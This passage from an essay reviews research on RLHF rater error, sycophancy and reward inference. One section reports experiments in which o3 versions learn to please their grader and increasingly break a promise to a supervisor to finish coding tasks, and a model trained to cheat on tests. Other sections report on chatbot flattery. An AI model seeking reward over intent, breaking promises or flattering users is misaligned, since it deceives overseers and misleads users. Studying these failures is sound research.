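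Under *authority*, raters decide how the system should behave, and their decision gives the developer a reason to comply even if the developer disagrees. A developer who treats raters as a "mini-legislature", in Coyne's phrase, doesn't have to infer their hidden values, just as someone counting votes doesn't have to work out what the voters secretly wanted. This is the best case for the reply that RLHF only needs approval.

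But it requires justifying the raters' authority. Coyne doubts that merely being hired to label a system's outputs gives someone authority over its behaviour. He suggests that the raters should be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer should agree to be bound by their judgments. A developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the designers violates both conditions. As an example of work in this spirit, Coyne cites jury learning, a 2022 method that models each rater separately and requires the developer to state openly which groups should decide, and in what proportions.

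Even legitimate raters can be misinformed. A representative group may be able to settle whether a chatbot should give blunt answers. But if it picks the wrong answer about two medicines because that answer sounds confident, it has made a mistake about the medicines rather than decided that dangerous advice is acceptable. Coyne would therefore have raters follow the designers on style, exercise authority on whether to take a stance in political controversies, and supply evidence on medical doses.

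A single label often covers all of these at once. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgement for each quality, with instructions to suit. He notes that InstructGPT's designers told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harmless to use. If some raters applied the company's standard and others their own, the reward model learned an unintended mixture of the two.

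### Approval and accuracy

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* puts raters in different roles in two similar-looking experiments. In the first, crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, while a separate group scored the same outputs for quality by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression, quality scores fell most when a model refused a reasonable request, and much less when an output contained a factual error or misstated information from the request.

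The second group could use any criteria, so it is hard to tell whether they cared less about facts than about getting an answer, or cared but didn't notice the errors. The crowdworkers who marked the errors probably missed many, which would make factual errors look less important in the regression than they were.

The second experiment is more revealing because the raters had a definite task. The researchers instructed the models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors using Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully examined 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

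| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, though the researchers found them the least accurate. The crowdworkers' job was to find errors, so we can't explain this by saying they enjoy confident prose.

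The researchers' own figures are uncertain. The 300 answers covered five styles, including two that varied the complexity of the language, so each percentage probably rests on about 60 answers or fewer. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% would then be only two or three answers. The researchers also admit that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. The 22-percentage-point gap between them and the crowdworkers on assertive answers is much harder to dismiss.

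Quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68). Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores.

### Approval and flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to flattery from a chatbot. In two of their experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict, without being told that users of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In a third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or critical. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on seven-point scales.

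| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the flattering replies more and were more willing to return for similar advice. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

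Some participants may have wanted reassurance, and their approval would then show that they got what they wanted. But participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they wanted an honest outside opinion, they were mistaken in thinking they had received one, and their high ratings reflect that mistake.

Each participant in the experiments saw and rated only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between flattery and criticism as a rater in RLHF would. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who became more confident may have been right.

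Labels from real preference datasets show a weaker pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

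This counts against the idea that raters generally reward flattery. But the effect can be larger in the cases that matter, even when the average is small. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues found that optimising against the scores can then amplify a lean towards agreement.

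Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because the people comparing responses had different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter picks the response they personally like, the HH-RLHF crowdworkers imagined that they had written the request, and a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the roles may not explain the whole difference. If they explain even part of it, what people approve of depends on the role they are given, and someone has to choose that role before a developer can measure approval.

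### When a model learns to please its grader

Training can also go wrong even when raters approve of the right outputs, because a model might learn to produce whatever its grader rewards instead of learning to produce good outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. The developer therefore faces a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with the AI system in place of the person, since two different aims fit the same behaviour.

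Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader or OpenAI's leadership by changing what it had learned about their preferences. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leadership wanted honesty. They swapped these preferences in the second copy's documents. If the first copy is then more willing than the second to finish the task by any means, the model is following the grader rather than the leadership.

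They first tried the method, with documents about coding style, on three models, each trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

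| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also found a large effect in a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, that version shifted an average of 86 points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

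The grader in these documents was an automated program that scores code, so the experiment doesn't show that training on human labels has the same effect. The increase in o3 was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others. But the result shows a weakness in using approval as the only test. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise less often than the early one, so a developer who looked only at that condition would have judged the late version more honest.

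## What further evidence could separate a rater's values from errors

A developer who wants good answers, not just approved ones, needs some comparisons where evidence other than the label shows which answer is better. Similarly, the clerk with the parcels can open a few boxes and weigh the packaging. If the company packs all its parcels in much the same way, the clerk can then subtract that weight from the readings for the rest.

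Suppose raters have to pick the more accurate answer about the two medicines, and pharmacists have already established that A, B and C deserve 2, 1 and 0 for accuracy. The raters choose as before: A over B 73% of the time, C over A 73% and C over B 88%. With the values fixed, the developer can adjust only β. If each pair has equally many labels, the best fit is −0.43, as if the raters were trying to choose badly. This fit predicts that they will choose A over B about 40% of the time, not 73%, so the developer can see that the model is wrong. If the developer adds a term for a confident tone, the model reproduces all three frequencies with β = 1 and a tone bias of 3. Two adjustable numbers can't match every possible set of three frequencies, so this model could have failed too.

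The Bradley–Terry formula fits the same labels perfectly without the pharmacists' values, so the fit does not reveal the bias. Once those values are known, the bias is ordinary misspecification. It causes wrong predictions, and a better rater model can correct them. The developer can then take 3 points off confident answers to other questions, if the bias is the same there. A check like this would also show the average bias of Dana and Eli, which their labels did not determine.

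### Learning how people go wrong

An early test of this idea used behaviour instead of labels. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* whether a neural network could learn how someone plans, so that researchers wouldn't have to guess the person's biases. They simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the chance of slipping, or gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. Each kind of planner also had a noisy version.

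The network was trained on 7,000 cases with known rewards to learn how the person turned rewards into moves. It then inferred the rewards from the moves in 1,000 new cases. This assumes the person plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, because people may have different habits for different tasks.

Shah and colleagues also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this is difficult, since someone who maximises R makes the same moves as someone who minimises −R. Shah and colleagues therefore started the network as a rational planner and then adjusted it to fit the data. For comparison, they also ran a version without that starting point.

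The table gives their results for the simulated person who gave in to temptation. The middle column shows how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

| How the observer modelled the person's planning | Reward collected | Moves predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on cases with known rewards | 91% | 59% |
| Network that started as a rational planner | 88% | 62% |
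| Network with no such start | 3% | 71% |
| Exact calculation of near-rational planning | 96% | 25% |

The network with no rational start predicted the most moves but learned almost nothing useful about the rewards. The exact calculation predicted the fewest moves and learned the most about the rewards. The share of moves predicted is a crude measure, because several moves are often equally good. Still, a developer who chose between these models by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned the least about the rewards.

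Across all twelve kinds of simulated person, the network trained on known rewards collected 89.5% of the available reward on average. A network that assumed perfect planning collected 67.0%, and one that assumed Boltzmann rationality collected 79.7%. So learning the biases helped, but the network planned poorly. For a perfectly rational person, it collected 87%, while the exact calculation collected 98%. But the exact calculation collected only 9% when that person sometimes moved at random.

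In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. This avoids modelling the planner. They prove that with enough examples and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by how likely each one is. No other policy chosen from the behaviour alone does better on average than one that maximises this inferred reward. But if the same behaviour comes equally often from people who value an outcome at 2 and people who value it at 0, the network will predict 1, which is wrong for both. The proof also requires new behaviour to come from the same source as the training examples.

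In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrations got no closer. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method recovered nearly all the reward for every kind of simulated person.

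The method needed a lot of data. The standard training set had 1,280 tasks with 10,000 scored states each. In a version where the demonstrations circled the wrong spot, the method closed 78% of the distance with this set but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 scored states each. A simulator supplied all the scores, and a program produced all the demonstrations. Someone usually has to estimate the value of a chatbot's answer, and Schwarzer and colleagues consider extending the method to estimated rewards an important open problem.

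### Estimating how reliable people are

A developer may not need to learn a whole planner. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated only β, separately for each type of feedback. They gave people a known reward to pursue, such as points for landing on squares of a certain colour, and found the β that made those people's choices most probable. They then used that β to infer rewards that the algorithm wasn't given.

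Estimating β can help even when people's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. One simulated person was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense rewards. Assuming β = 1 led to a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random. Estimating β reduced the regret to 0.11, and modeling both biases exactly reduced it to 0.05.

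Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater mistakenly picks an answer worth 2 points less than the other. Under the rater's true values, this choice has a probability of 12% if the developer assumes β = 1, but less than one in 20,000 if the developer assumes β = 5. With β = 5, the developer will reject the true values because of a single mistake.

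Their test with real people had only seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Demonstrating was difficult because they had to steer a marker that moved six times a second and sometimes slid off course. Estimating β helped most when the computer could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It also improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people nearly always compared correctly. They had unlimited time to compare two paths, and the screen showed how long each path spent on each colour. Comparing medical advice is much harder, so the result doesn't show that developers can safely leave β at 1 in RLHF.

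A single β also can't represent an error that is always in the same direction. In the simulations, estimating β didn't help with people who overrated their chances of a good outcome. For one very short-sighted person, the Boltzmann formula fitted the behaviour well, but about equally well with every candidate reward. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes an experimenter can "incept" a reward function into someone's head, which may be difficult outside simple games.

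Later work lets β vary. Liu and colleagues describe giving each rater a separate β as a common approach, but point out that a rater's β then stays the same in every context. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each label its own β. An AI judge reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. A higher probability of bias gives the label a lower β.

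One of their examples is a well-known question about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues took questions like this from two datasets and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it.

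The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge assigns a β of 0.1 to labels it considers biased and 0.9 to the others. With three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer, an ordinary fit puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1 points, while the adjusted fit puts the correct answer ahead by 1.7. If the judge mixes up the two kinds of label, the biased answer leads by 4.2 points, which is worse than with no adjustment. Horter and colleagues found that, for some biases, their judge systematically pointed to the wrong answer. They used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to identify these biases, then reversed the judge's verdicts on them.

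### Choices with uncertain outcomes

An observer can learn more about people's values from some choices than from others, even when nobody knows those values in advance. Almost everyone would release a traveller whose perfectly accurate test shows no sign of a dangerous disease, so an observer learns little from that decision about how they weigh freedom against public health. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, point out that people's decisions differ when the traveller has some symptoms and no test result.

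Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A doctor who treats everyone with at least a 20% chance of having one, and nobody below that, must consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as needless treatment. An observer can find this threshold by watching where the decisions change. If patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 74 decisions are enough to find it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. It takes 738 if only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, and no number of decisions is enough if every case is obvious.

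The method can also handle some systematic mistakes. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can work out what those two measurements imply about each patient and use that to find the threshold. An observer who doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses may still be able to infer both the measurements and the threshold, if they see more decisions and some further mathematical conditions hold.

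This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because Laidlaw and Russell restrict the possible planners. In their model, the doctor prefers correct decisions to wrong ones and makes the best use of whatever information they consider. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the observer knows how symptoms relate to heart attacks.

Chan and colleagues give a related example in which a bias reveals values. Two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimist risks it to reach the larger one, so an observer who knows the person is optimistic can tell which reward is larger.

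A developer could ask raters whether a chatbot should answer a medical question or refer the user to a doctor, and tell them the chance that its answer is wrong. If a rater switches to the referral when this chance reaches 10%, they seem to consider a wrong answer nine times as bad as a right answer is good. But people often misjudge probabilities. If the rater reacts to 10% as if it were 20%, they really consider a wrong answer only four times as bad. To find out which is true, the developer would have to test separately how the rater responds to probabilities, for example with bets for known prizes.

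### Judgements after more thought

Researchers could also ask the same rater again with more time, better information or a chance to hear both sides. Suppose a rater chooses the confident answer C over A 73% of the time at first, but only 12% of the time after an hour with a reference book on drug interactions. The log-odds of choosing C have fallen by 3, which is the size of the original error if the rater's values haven't changed.

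*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compares crowdworkers' error checks on 300 answers with careful checks by the researchers. But different people did the two sets of checks, so the gap might partly reflect differences between the two groups. A stricter test would compare each rater's quick labels with labels the same rater gave after careful thought.

When a rater revises a judgement, further evidence would have to show that the second judgement is better and not just different. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. They may have recognised a mistake, or they may have abandoned a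 reasonable view because the argument was skilful.

A developer could investigate this by giving one group the case for A first and another the case for C first. If the two groups reach very different judgements, the order has influenced them, and at least one group's considered judgement is unreliable. Agreement would be reassuring, but both groups may still share a mistake that neither argument addressed.

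Ghafouri and colleagues list some signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, it predicts what the person does, and it fits their related attitudes. Checking for these signs helps identify answers with no real opinion behind them, but it doesn't rule out an error the person makes consistently. Someone who has always trusted confident doctors would show all these signs and could still choose C by mistake.

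### How the rater reached the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what people do, so evidence about how they came to do it might help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice's poker game and write two short programs for her. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Alice's cards are strong and Bob seems confident, so both programs call. But someone who could read the programs would know that Alice wants the money if she is running the first and wants to lose to Bob if she is running the second.

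This works only if the variables in the programs mean what their names suggest. A variable called "P_win" may not track the chance of winning, and a human brain has no named variables. Anyone trying to read Alice's motives from her brain would first have to work out which activity represents the cards, which represents Bob, and what counts as wanting.

Response times are much easier to collect. Several recent papers interpret them with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets the average speed of this build-up equal to the difference between the two answers' scores. If the developer ignores the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. A larger difference leads to a faster choice, so *ResponseRank* (2025) uses speed as a sign of how strong a preference is.

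Response times could help distinguish fixing a spelling error from replacing dangerous medical advice when raters choose the improvement 99.9% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second. With the boundaries that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the second choice would take about 25% less time on average, though differences in reading time might well hide this. The same paper proves that labels alone can't always reveal the values of a new kind of rater, and that adding response times removes this obstacle if people follow the model. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average value that people who disagree place on an answer.

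Response speed still can't show whether a rater's preference for a confident tone is a value or a bias. The model also starts every choice exactly midway between the boundaries, so it can't represent a rater who leans towards the left-hand answer before reading either.

Other records of the process could rule out particular explanations. Suppose answer A ends with a warning about a dangerous interaction, and the screen log shows that the rater never scrolled down to it. The label can't reflect how much the rater values the warning. This conclusion assumes only that people can't weigh what they haven't seen. But the log doesn't show what the rater would have chosen after reading the warning. Developers would also have to keep such records, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for analysis typically contain only the prompts, the answers and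 the labels.

### Who decides what counts as an error

All these methods need someone to decide what counts as an error. The pharmacists decide which answers are accurate, Horter and colleagues' datasets specify which answers are biased, and whoever asks raters to think again decides when they have thought enough. This is easy for the Linda question, because probability theory gives the correct answer, but harder for the Allais paradox. If a developer treats the standard theory's answer as correct, anyone who still disagrees after careful thought will count as biased. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, any division of behaviour into values and mistakes also depends on who makes it, and even on how the question was presented to them.

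The developer also has to assume that errors carry over from the test cases to the cases that matter. The raters who compared answers about medicines for accuracy had a tone bias of 3. In ordinary RLHF, raters choose the answer they consider better, and some may reasonably like a confident tone. If tone adds 4 to the log-odds there, 3 may be the same error and 1 a value. Or raters may be less careful when nobody has told them to focus on accuracy, and all 4 may be error. To find out, the developer would need some ordinary comparisons where the right answer is already known, including how much a confident tone is worth, but that is what the developer was using the test cases to learn. If the developer brings in experts to judge those comparisons, someone has to decide whether the experts are biased too.

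One reply is that people can end the chain at a few openly stated assumptions that nearly everyone accepts. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something like this, and write that their result is "no reason for despair".

This reply is stronger than it may seem, because the assumptions often don't have to be precise. In the medicine example, the developer only has to assume that more than two thirds of the tone's effect is error to conclude that C is the worst answer. People who disagree about how much a confident tone is worth could still agree on that assumption for advice about drug interactions. It is also easier to challenge when stated openly than when hidden in a formula.

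The reply is weaker for questions such as how bluntly a chatbot should tell someone that their novel is bad. A gentle tone may be most of what makes an answer good, or it may keep the writer from hearing something they need to know. There is no expert, like the pharmacist, who can settle this, and thoughtful people will disagree about which side of any threshold the figure falls on.

Wide agreement doesn't prove that a judgment is correct. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, so a developer who relied on the majority would have marked the correct answer as the error. The correct answer is convincing because anyone can follow the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When no such argument exists, the developer can still choose an assumption about what counts as an error and say whose view it represents, but can't claim to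 have found it in the data.
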